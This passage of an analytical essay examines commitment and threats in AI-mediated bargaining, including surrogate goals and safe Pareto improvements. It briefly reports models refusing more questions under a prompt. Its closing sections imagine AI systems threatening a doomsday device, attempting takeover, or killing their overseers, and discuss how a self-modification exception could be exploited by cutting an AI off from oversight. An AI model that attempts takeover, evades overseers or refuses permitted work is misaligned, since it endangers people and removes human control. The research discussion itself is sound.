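The exception is another equilibrium of the same game, in which firm B always commits and firm A always gives way. Firm A then gets 30 with or without a limit, so it loses nothing by accepting one. A small supplier dealing with a dominant buyer may well be in this position. The buyer, which expects 70, has much more to lose from a limit on its own agent.

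### How much a player can gain by committing first

Game theorists have studied the advantage of commitment in general by comparing two versions of a game. In one, both players choose at the same time. In the other, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses the best reply. The leader may also commit to a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with announced probabilities.

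von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that such a leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. It also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. In games with exact ties between payoffs, the leader may have a range of possible results, and the comparison is then between ranges. The basic reason is that the leader can always announce the lottery it would have used anyway, and the follower's old reply is still a best reply. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), they extended the analysis to a broader class of games.

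The demand for 70 fits this result, since a sole leader gets 70 and no equilibrium of the original game gives it more. But 70 was already possible without a leader, in the equilibrium where the other agent always yields. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows more generally that, except in degenerate games, the outcome of the leader's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment if that commitment is to a single fixed action. So in the two firms' case, commitment only settles which firm gives way. A custom or a reputation could also settle that, and limiting the agent would not remove either.

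Commitment can be worth far more when it supports a promise. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) defines three measures: a player's gain from committing to a fixed action, its gain from committing to a lottery, and how much better the lottery is than the fixed action. In the earlier case, firm B spends 30 in return for a promised payment of 50. Suppose that B's delivery is worth 100 to firm A.

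- If firm A can't commit, it would keep the money, so firm B doesn't deliver and both get 0.
- If firm A commits to paying, it gets 50 and firm B gets 20.
- If firm A commits to a lottery that pays slightly more than 60 per cent of the time, firm B barely breaks even and firm A expects about 70.

The lottery is worth 1.4 times as much to firm A as the plain promise. Without commitment, firm A would get nothing, so its gain over that baseline has no upper limit as a ratio. A limit that removed the power to make promises would hurt firm A badly, and firm B would lose the 20 it gets from a plain promise. That is a good reason not to limit an agent's promises, but it doesn't support letting the agent lock in demands.

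All these results assume that the follower sees the commitment, that the leader can't revoke it, and that the follower then does whatever pays best. They also assume only one leader. When both firms can commit, each expects 42, which is less than the 50 each gets when neither can. The theory therefore supports the claim that a firm would like to be the only one with commitment power, but not the much stronger claim that firms benefit from having it.

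### What rivals can do and what they know

Real commitments are less firm than the theory requires, because the side that makes one can usually drop it at some cost.

A limited agent can take advantage of this by holding out. Suppose firm B's commitment to 70 holds with probability h, and firm B accepts an even split when it fails. Firm A then expects 50(1 − h) from holding out and 30 from giving way, so it does better by holding out if h is below 0.4. This threshold rises with firm B's demand, reaching 0.8 for a demand of 90, because firm A gets less by giving way. Firm A's agent needs no commitment power to hold out, but bystanders lose 50 each time it does so and firm B's commitment holds.

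Leskelä found serious drawbacks in every mechanism an advanced AI system might use to bind itself, so many rivals would probably struggle to pass the 40 per cent mark. Smart contracts and simple published price floors are the most likely exceptions.

A rival also has to know about an agent's limit to exploit it. Suppose half of all agents are limited and nobody can tell which. The unlimited ones can then commit 80 per cent of the time before committing stops being profitable, so 40 per cent of all agents commit, the same share as if no agent were limited. A limited agent gets 30 from committed rivals and 50 from the rest, for an average of 42, which is what it would get without a limit.

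A secret limit does not leave the principal worse off as long as no more than 60 per cent of agents have one. It also does not help bystanders, since 16 per cent of negotiations still fail. The reduction in conflict and the risk of exploitation both come from rivals knowing about the limit. If a ban is in a published model specification, a rival that can identify the model can look it up.

Rivals who know nothing about an agent may also guess that it will accept poor terms. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, ran an ultimatum game in which the responder could send a delegate. When the proposer could not observe the delegation contract, the responder got a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to accept low offers. A firm in that position would do better to show that its agent can reject low offers.

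### Whether a limited agent can still refuse

Some limits barely reduce an agent's power to refuse. An agent banned from making conditional threats can still turn down any offer, and a ratification veto can even strengthen its refusals if the manager who holds the veto is known to be hard to please.

Execution vetoes and revocable mandates do weaken resistance. A manager who can drop a demand for 70 can also drop a refusal to go below 50, and firm B knows that she would rather have 30 than nothing. The objection is therefore much stronger against these two limits than against a ban on threats.

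Being free to refuse doesn't protect firm A if firm B has already bound itself, because refusing then leaves firm A with 0 instead of 30 and bystanders 50 worse off. To prevent the demand, firm A's agent has to convince firm B beforehand that it will refuse. This takes some commitment power, but only enough to resist.

### Experiments with people

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested what happens when one side can commit and the other can't. They had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros in pairs over 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. A proposer offered a split and a responder set the lowest share he would accept. If the two didn't match, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

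A third of the students played this basic game. In a second version, the responder could first announce a minimum he could not take back. In a third, both players could commit at the same moment. If only the responder can commit, a selfish one should demand 10 euros, because the proposer would get 2 euros whether he agreed or refused.

No responder committed to 10 euros. The average responder commitment across the two versions with commitments was about 6.4 euros. By the last round, responders who alone could commit earned about 2.3 euros more than responders in the basic game, while the proposers facing them earned about as much as proposers in the basic game. The responders' gain came mostly from a chance of agreement that was about 21 percentage points higher. Over all 16 rounds, the side without commitment power earned about as much as the side with it.

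The players also did not clash much when both could commit. They clashed more often in early rounds, but by the end nearly every commitment on either side was for 5 or 6 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain these results.

The experiment is encouraging for limited bargainers, but I would not rely on it for AI agents. An even split was obvious, the stakes were small, and people care about fairness in a way that an agent told to maximise profit may not.

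 Some of the responders who alone could commit did keep asking for more than half, and proposers partly learned to give in to them.

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both a minimum and the penalty for backing down from it. Many chose a penalty too small to bind them, though proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough. But responders didn't change their commitments when they learned what the proposer had committed to, so a visible commitment may not make the other side yield as reliably as the theory assumes.

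Other experiments added a human agent. *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000) found that bargaining was substantially less efficient when agents did it instead of their principals. According to *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), talks failed 6 per cent of the time when held face to face and roughly 15 per cent when held through agents whom the principal could instruct only once. It made little difference whether the agent earned a fixed fee or a commission. The main cause of failure was the price limit the principal imposed. When principals could consult their agents four times, the side with an agent got an even bigger share, so closer human control did not make these agents easier to exploit.

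*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* also reports a new experiment with agents who had no stake in the result. These agents treated a price floor or ceiling much like a statement of what the principal wanted, even when the limit left them free to offer something else. If AI agents do the same, a cap a firm intends only for emergencies could shift its agent's everyday offers.

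Bargaining through an agent can make a side tougher or softer. Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, although the delegate gave them no extra commitment power. By contrast, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015), in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, found that principals who had to hire agents from a competitive market ended up making significantly higher offers than those who made offers themselves. They attribute the difference partly to the responders' power to reject offers and partly to the agents' contracts.

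Toughness also helps only if the other side adjusts to it. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales, which encourages a manager to produce more. Theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus. They rarely did, and avoiding it was the better choice because managers with unequal contracts did not behave as the theory predicts.

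### Language models of unequal strength

There is less evidence on AI agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, model the choice of an agent as a game played before the agents meet. They use data from GLEE, a benchmark in which 13 language models bargained with each other by alternating offers. The settings varied in the penalty for delay, the information each side had, the maximum length of the talks and the way the agents communicated.

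Suppose Alice and Bob each pick the model that serves them best against the other's choice, and Alice's agent makes the first offer. In the only equilibrium, Alice uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alice then scores 0.047 on the benchmark's scale and Bob scores 0.026, so their self-interested choices lead to quite unequal results.

| Rule set by the platform | Change in the joint score |
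|---|---|
| Both must use a Gemini model, but not Gemini 1.5 Flash | +11% |
| Both must use a Gemini model, including Gemini 1.5 Flash | +11% or a loss, depending on the equilibrium |
| Vouchers for those who follow a recommended pairing | +30%, at a cost of about 10% of the original score |

A shared restriction on agents can help, but adding a single model to the list creates an equilibrium worse than having no restriction. The models named date from 2024 and early 2025. The data don't show whether a model did well because it was tough or because it reasoned better.

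The board game that Wyse and colleagues used comes closer to the question of exploitation. In it, the stronger agents drove much harder bargains over points than over chips, so whether the weaker side suffers may depend on what the agents can bind themselves to. None of these experiments tested an AI agent that can lock in a demand against one that can't.

### What might hold a rival back

Firm A may be able to take its business elsewhere. Suppose approaching another firm costs 5, and half of the other firms have limited agents. Firm A needs two approaches on average to find a firm that will split evenly. After search costs, it ends up with an average of 40, compared with 30 from firm B. Searching is worthwhile if more than a quarter of the other firms have limited agents.

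Other firms also have reason to seek out firm A, because they get more from a limited agent than from an unlimited one. An unlimited counterpart gets 70 instead of 42, and a limited counterpart gets 50 instead of 30. Firm A earns 30 instead of 42 when it meets an unlimited rival, so it would need 40 per cent more of these deals to make up the loss. Some firms might manage that, but a state can't make up the loss this way because it can't choose its neighbours.

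If the firms deal with each other repeatedly and firm B demands 70 every week, firm A can also respond by refusing for a week. It gives up 30, but if firm B then returns to an even split, firm A gains 20 in every later week and recovers the loss within two weeks. If firm B keeps demanding 70 for three weeks before it gives in, firm A gives up 90 and needs about five weeks to recover it. Bystanders lose 50 in each week without a deal. The tactic fails if firm B cannot revoke its demand.

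Reputation can discourage greedy demands or encourage them. Customers may avoid a firm known for making them. In Glass's game, the other players avoided the strategy of always keeping everything, and it came last. But firm B may want a reputation for never backing down, because that would make its next demand more credible. DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining leaves reputation out because only two agents interact at a time, so it fits one-off encounters better than ordinary trade.

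The law protects a limited agent from extortion much better than from a firm demand. Courts can set aside a contract signed under duress, but hard bargaining over a price is not duress, and a court would probably enforce a 70–30 split.

These replies are weakest in rare, high-stakes negotiations between states and in deals with agents that nobody can trace afterwards, because the limited side often has no other partner, no second round and no court to appeal to.

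### Whether the principal's loss should count

The cost of a one-sided limit has to be weighed against what it saves bystanders. Both depend on how much the rival demands.

| Committed demand | Limited firm gets | Each firm expects if neither is limited | Cost of the limit to the firm | Bystanders save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2 |
| 70 | 30 | 42 | 12 | 8 |
| 80 | 20 | 32 | 12 | 18 |
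| 90 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 32 |

The firm never loses more than 12.5 from the limit, because larger demands also make the contest without limits worse for it. The harm avoided for bystanders keeps growing as demands rise. At a demand of 70, it would exceed the firm's loss if bystanders lost more than 75 in each clash instead of 50. So the premise that the principal's loss matters more is plausible for modest demands with mild side effects and implausible for extreme demands or dangerous disputes.

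One could also argue that the principal has no claim to the money it loses. Without limits, firm A does better than 30 only because its agent sometimes commits, which puts bystanders at risk. Similarly, a haulier who saves money by running lorries on worn brakes can't demand compensation when the law makes him replace the brakes, even if a competitor still runs on worn ones. He can fairly ask the authorities to inspect the competitor too.

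This argument is persuasive about gains above an even split, but less so about the fall from 50 to 30, since firm A endangers nobody by wanting half. It also offers little reassurance to a state whose territory is threatened, or to a customer whose cheap assistant has a limit that a large company's custom-built agent lacks. Both object that the limit makes them bear the losses from someone else's aggression.

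### Why competition wears down voluntary limits

A firm gains by removing the limits on its own agent, even if it would prefer that all agents had them. The gain grows as more firms accept publicly visible limits.

| Share of agents with limits | A limited firm expects | An unlimited firm expects | Gain from dropping the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Half | 40 | 56 | 16 |
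| Almost all | 50 | 70 | 20 |

A voluntary code is therefore hardest to sustain when compliance is highest. A penalty above 20 per negotiation would keep every firm in the code, while one below 12 would keep none.

If nobody can check who follows the code, a firm that secretly drops its limit while everyone else complies also gets 70 instead of 50. Other firms would do the same until negotiations failed as often as they would without the code.

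Developers face similar pressure from their customers. A customer who switches from a limited to an unlimited agent gains 12 to 20 per negotiation, and the customers most eager to make demands will switch first. A developer might respond by letting large clients turn the limit off. Firms can also weaken a limit without abandoning it, for instance by giving managers less time to review a commitment or shortening a cooling-off period.

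Madmon and Tennenholtz give an invented example of how such choices can leave everyone worse off. Two firms each choose an expensive or a cheap model for their negotiating agents. The second firm can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which shifts bargaining power towards it. Each firm does best with the cheap model whatever the other does, and the second firm always does best by adding the tool, so both end up with a payoff of 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, the first would have got 3.91 and the second 4.23.

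If the platform that hosts the negotiation forbids the tool, both firms still choose cheap models, but the first gets 4.62 and the second 3.85, which raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that such bans can stifle useful tools and tempt firms to get around them, and that markets sometimes correct themselves. The second firm is slightly worse off under the ban, so it has a reason to move to a platform that allows the tool, and a platform that wants its business has a reason to lift the ban.

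## Reducing the harm of conflict without weakening the principal

Voluntary limits fail because a firm gains by dropping its limit while its rivals keep theirs. A designer can respond by making each firm's limit depend on its rivals' limits, by letting an agent commit only to resisting, or by making conflicts less destructive without changing who is likely to win.

### Limits that apply only while rivals accept them

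Suppose firm A's agent stays flexible as long as the same rule binds firm B's agent, and otherwise bargains without a limit. Each firm gets 50 if firm B adopts the rule and expects 42 if firm B refuses. Refusing loses firm B 8, whereas it would gain firm B 20 if firm A's limit were unconditional. The conditional rule removes the Prisoner's Dilemma from the decision to accept a limit, although a dominant buyer that already expects 70 would still refuse.

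The rule protects firm A partly at the expense of bystanders. When firm B refuses, an unconditional limit leaves firm A with 30, and bystanders lose nothing. The reciprocal limit gives firm A 42, but bystanders can expect to lose 8.

Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with a copy of itself, works in the same way. Laws could also work this way. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) suggest that countries could write climate bills whose obligations depend on the terms of other countries' bills.

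Firm A would have to verify several things about firm B's limit:

- It applies to every agent that firm B might send, so that no unlimited one is waiting in reserve.
- It covers every way of locking in a demand. A limit on smart contracts is useless if firm B can publish a binding price floor instead.
- Firm B can't lift it before firm A finds out. If the news takes five minutes, firm B has five minutes in which to commit to 70.
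- It will actually start. If each limit waits for the other to take effect, neither ever does, so the firms need an agreed starting time.

These checks don't have to be perfect, but they do have to catch most breaches. Suppose firm A detects a secret breach with probability r and then lifts its own limit in time. If firm B cheats, its expected payoff is 70(1 − r) + 42r, which is less than 50 if r is above about 0.71.

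A reciprocal limit is itself a conditional commitment, because firm B can't rely on a rule that firm A can drop at will. A total ban on commitment would therefore forbid reciprocal limits, but a ban on conditional threats would still allow them, because if firm B refuses, firm A only bargains as it would have without the rule.

Another option is to let an agent commit to 70 but withdraw if it finds that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a rival could exploit this by making a high demand and waiting for the agent to withdraw. An agent that foresees this may prefer an unconditional commitment.

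### Commitments only to resist

A developer could let an agent bind itself never to yield to threats but forbid it to make any. Suppose firm B threatens to do 100 of damage to firm A unless it is paid 30, and doing the damage would cost firm B 10. If firm A's agent pays with probability y and firm B always carries out its threat after a refusal, firm B's expected profit is 30y − 10(1 − y), which is positive only if y is above 0.25. The agent therefore deters the threat if it is known to pay less than a quarter of the time. Threats that are cheaper to carry out are harder to deter. If the damage cost firm B only 1, the agent would have to pay less than about 3 per cent of the time.

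But suppose that a share b of the rivals that might threaten firm A have already committed to their threats or never learn of the policy. Never paying then costs firm A an average of 100b per rival, while always paying costs 30. Never paying is better only if b is below 30 per cent, or below 3 per cent if the threatened damage is 1,000. A developer can keep b low by publishing the policy early and applying it to all its models, but the policy remains riskiest against the largest threats.

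In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report that in preliminary tests, some language models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. They consider it unclear whether that is a reasonable strategy.

Refusing threats doesn't protect firm A from a demand for 70, because that demand isn't a threat. To guard against it, firm A's agent would need to commit to a minimum share. If both agents commit to accepting no less than 50, both minimums can be met, and a rival that sees the minimum before committing will take 50 rather than nothing. But agents with different standards of fairness could still clash, as in the earlier case where one claimed 67 and the other 50. If each set its minimum 10 below what it thought fair, the minimums would be 57 and 40, which total less than 100. The drawback is that a rival that knows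 an agent's minimum can push the agent down to it.

### What makes a Pareto improvement safe

When a reciprocal limit or a commitment to resist fails, the two sides suffer the full harm of the conflict. A *safe Pareto improvement* reduces that harm. It is a change in how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever strategies they began with.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who delegate a game to representatives. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, restate it in a more general form. They don't try to predict how anyone will play a particular game. Instead, they make two assumptions about how play in different games is related:

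1. Removing a strictly dominated option, one that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does, doesn't change how people play.
2. If two games without such options have the same structure and differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs, people play them in the same way.

These assumptions let us match each outcome of an old game with an outcome of a new one. If each new outcome is at least as good for everyone as the old outcome it matches, the new game is a safe Pareto improvement on the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) also requires at least one possible outcome to be strictly better for someone.

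*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The table lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| What the players choose | Original game | Agreed game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first holds firm | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second holds firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
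| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the agreed game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to hold firm or yield as before. Both can accept the new game even if each is sure the other would have backed down.

The extra value comes from complete concession, which the second player would never choose alone because it would leave the first player with 8 and the second with nothing. In the agreed game, if only the first player holds firm, the second concedes completely and the first gives it 3 in return. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1.

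### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies this idea to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a business owner, Bob, whose rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out her threat, both lose. Bob can prevent his part of the loss as follows:

1. He gives his AI agent an added goal, which is to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements.
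2. Alice verifies that the agent really has this goal.
3. She threatens to burn the money instead of threatening to run the advertisements.
4. The agent gives in exactly as often as it would have to the original threat.
5. If it refuses, Alice burns her money and Bob's business is unharmed.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the time firm A's agent gives in to firm B's demand for 30, and that firm B does the damage whenever the agent refuses. Firm A then expects to lose 58, made up of 18 in payments and 40 in damage. With a surrogate goal, it expects to lose only the 18. Firm B expects to gain 14 in both cases, because it collects the same payments and spends the same 10 after a refusal.

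Firm B has no reason to switch to the surrogate threat if it gains the same either way. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for the threatener. If burning 9 influences the agent as much as an attack costing 10, firm B expects a payoff of 14.4 and prefers to burn money. Firm A could also make its agent less willing to yield to ordinary threats, but this would backfire if firm B ignored the surrogate goal through incompetence and attacked anyway.

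A surrogate goal leaves the extortion in place, so firm A still pays 30 as often as before. A policy of never paying would save this money if it worked, but would expose firm A to 100 in damage if it didn't. The surrogate goal is safer when firm A can't tell how many of its rivals have already bound themselves. With a surrogate goal, firm A also doesn't have to judge what it could safely offer in return for being left alone.

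### A simulated contest

Two sides can also bargain as they normally would but replace the fight that would follow if bargaining failed. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

In the earlier territorial dispute, the land was worth 100, a war would cost each country 10, and a strong country 2 would win 60 per cent of the time. The countries could proceed in this way:

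1. They agree on a simulation of the war and bind themselves to honour its result.
2. Each makes the demand it would have made anyway.
3. If the demands are compatible, they settle.
4. If not, they run the simulation, and the winner takes the land.

A real war would give country 1 an average of 30 and country 2 an average of 50. The simulation gives them 40 and 60 because it avoids the losses from fighting.

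Honouring the result is the difficult part. If country 1 loses the simulation, it gets nothing, although it could still expect 30 from a real war. It will accept the loss only if it has firmly committed to do so, so a ban on all commitments would rule out this arrangement. The countries also have to agree on the odds. That may require sharing military secrets, which they could do through the conditional disclosure described earlier.

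An alternative to war can still involve violence. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80 per cent and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. They might agree that if talks fail, each will attempt a takeover without using the device. Both prefer this to destruction, even though they still disagree about how much each should get.

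### When each side would agree

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but a party may still fear that its willingness to adopt one will weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem using two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, and the second reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both principals get 0.

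Each assistant can use a *renegotiation program*, which starts with the strategy the assistant would have used anyway, such as insisting on its principal's favourite slot. If the other assistant also renegotiates and their strategies would clash, each proposes an improvement. If both propose the same one, perhaps the third slot, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep their original strategies.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side is willing to use such a program under these conditions:

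- The programs can read each other, and each principal chooses its program without first seeing the other's.
- Both sides know what every outcome is worth to each of them.
- Each side is certain that the other won't treat it worse merely for being willing to renegotiate.
- A side that expects the same payoff either way chooses to renegotiate.

The two sides might still want different improvements, so each program can offer a set of outcomes it would accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, both sides will include enough outcomes to guarantee each at least its worst efficient result. A result is efficient if nobody can improve on it without hurting someone else. The guaranteed minimum is 1 each for the meeting and 30 each for the two firms, which is what a firm gets by giving way to a demand for 70.

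This guarantee is low because the fallback shouldn't tempt firm B to bargain harder if a clash gives it no more than surrendering would have. But the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the published algorithm offers the fallback even to a counterpart that responds by bargaining harder, which invites exploitation. It thinks a conditional offer would fix this but has yet to confirm it. It is also still working out what happens when one side commits first, which matters because most of the dangers described earlier come from agents racing to commit first.

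### Whether cheaper conflict invites higher demands

Agents may make higher demands once a clash harms them less, just as people may drive less carefully once they have insurance. Suppose the two firms agree that after a clash each will get 30, the remaining 40 will go to charity, and the service to bystanders will continue. The benefit of this agreement depends on whether the agents then change their demands.

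| | Chance that each agent commits to 70 | Each firm expects | Bystanders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 40% | 42 | −8 |
| Fallback, same behaviour as before | 40% | 46.8 | 0 |
| Fallback, agents adjust to it | 100% | 30 | 0 |

With the fallback, a committed agent gets 70 against a flexible rival, while a flexible agent gets 50. Either gets 30 against a committed rival. Committing is therefore never worse, and it is better against a flexible rival, so both agents commit every time and each firm ends up with 30. The fallback still protects bystanders, but the firms would have done better without it.

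The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that might prevent this. *Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart hadn't joined the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60 whether or not its counterpart joins meets the first condition. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 had it known that the counterpart wouldn't join, leaving no fallback.

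Foreknowledge independence seems the more useful condition for bystanders, because it also stops an agent from raising its demands because it hopes for a fallback that never comes. However, firm B can't easily check what firm A's agent would have done in other circumstances. Surrogate goals may help if firm A adopts the goal first and then leaves the bargaining to the agent. The agent loses something it cares about whenever firm B burns money, so it has no reason to become reckless. But a principal who sets the demands himself after adopting the surrogate goal has much less to lose from a failed negotiation.

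### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models, using burning money as the surrogate threat. They compared four methods:

1. *A single prompt* explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples, so that it responds to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
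3. *A three-step procedure* asks the model whether a message contains a surrogate threat, has it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
4. *The three-step procedure with a trained translator* uses a model fine-tuned for the second step.

The separate conversations matter because a model that detects a surrogate threat may also infer that its principal has nothing to lose, and so refuse too often. In the three-step procedure, the model that makes the decision receives only an ordinary threat.

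The team used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

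They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. An agent with a well-made surrogate goal should behave normally in these and not, for instance, campaign against an artist who burns banknotes.

| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour when no threat is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
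| Fine-tuning | Best | 9 points |
| Single prompt, model reasons before answering | Much worse | Slightly over 5 points |
| Single prompt, model answers at once | Much worse | Over 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure, with or without the trained translator, had little or no effect on standard tests of ability. The single prompt did not affect GPT-4's scores but made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall because it has the fewest side effects. However, it didn't always work with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

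The models' default behaviour was also a problem. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to. A model that yields to any threat would pay in response to one about pineapple pizzas even without a surrogate goal.

The results suggest that a developer can build a surrogate goal into an agent, at least when the agent only chooses between giving in and refusing. They provide little evidence about whether this would reduce harm in practice, because no opponent in the experiments had to decide which threat to make. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. Real threats will often be harder to translate into equivalent surrogate threats. For example, if an attack on firm A would also hurt a supplier, a threat to burn money isn't an exact equivalent, because burning money wouldn't hurt the supplier.

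Firm B must also believe the goal is real. The three-step procedure may have an advantage here, since its steps are easier to inspect than a fine-tuned network. Firm B would still need proof that firm A runs the procedure on every threat.

### How often safe Pareto improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how widely the idea applies by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. They compared changing the agents' goals with using a *token game*, in which players make symbolic moves and a binding agreement translates them into real actions. They also let players burn some of their winnings or pay each other.

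| What the players can do | Share of games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| Give their agents different goals | 6% |
| Give their agents different goals and pay each other | 12% |
| Use a token game | 9% |
| Use a token game and burn winnings | 11% |
| Use a token game and pay each other | 46% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because in 33 per cent of all games only one player could gain. In those games the other player would lose nothing by agreeing, but might demand a share. Payments also created new ways to divide the gains, which made it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. Random games may be a poor guide to real disputes. The low figure for changing agents' goals doesn't mean that surrogate goals would work against only 6 per cent of threats.

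The two firms' game has no safe Pareto improvement of the kinds in the table. Every outcome except a clash already shares out the full 100, so the firms can't improve the clash while keeping the structure of the game the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider who bets on the result. Applied to the two firms, their scheme works like this:

1. The firms sell an outsider the right to receive 100 if their agents both commit to 70.
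2. The outsider expects this to happen 16 per cent of the time and pays 16, which the firms split.
3. If the agents do clash, the firms carry out the deal anyway and give the whole 100 to the outsider.

Each firm still gets 0 from a clash, so its agent has as much reason to avoid one as before. But the firm also gets 8 from the sale, which raises its expected total from 42 to 50. Bystanders lose nothing, because the deal always goes ahead. Unlike the fallback of 30, this arrangement doesn't reward higher demands.

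The firms must make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They must also keep the price hidden until the agents have chosen, so that it doesn't affect what each agent expects of the other. The outsider must have no influence over the talks, since someone who stands to receive 100 from a clash has a strong reason to provoke one.

### Rules that could block surrogate goals

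An AI developer might unintentionally prevent its systems from using these methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI system may never change its values without human approval. In the war between AI systems described earlier, nobody is left to approve a change, so the surviving systems could not adopt surrogate goals to limit further damage. The Center proposes an exception for surrogate goals when a system cannot consult a human, and expects this to add very little risk of misaligned behaviour.

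The rule exists because a system that can rewrite its own values may also remove the limits that its developer relies on. An exception would leave the system to judge whether a change is a surrogate goal and whether humans are out of reach. An attacker could exploit the second condition by cutting the system's connection to its overseers, which could also defeat a human veto. The first condition is also hard to judge, and the Center itself finds that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.

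An emergency exception would probably also come too late. The Center notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, and the systems fighting a war will have made many such commitments by the time it has killed all the overseers.

A better solution would be for humans to approve particular surrogate goals before deploying an agent. They could test for side effects, as Oesterheld and colleagues did, and show the approved goal to likely counterparts. The agent could then use it without contacting anyone, and the general ban on changing its own values could stay in force. This wouldn't cover threats that nobody foresaw, but an agent that invented a surrogate goal during a crisis would have to convince its counterpart that the goal was genuine.

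Developers may not need to change an agent's values. The Center points out that a narrow policy on how the agent responds to surrogate threats can have the same effect, and the three-step procedure is close to such a policy. A developer could therefore write the rule on human approval to explicitly allow approved procedures of this kind.
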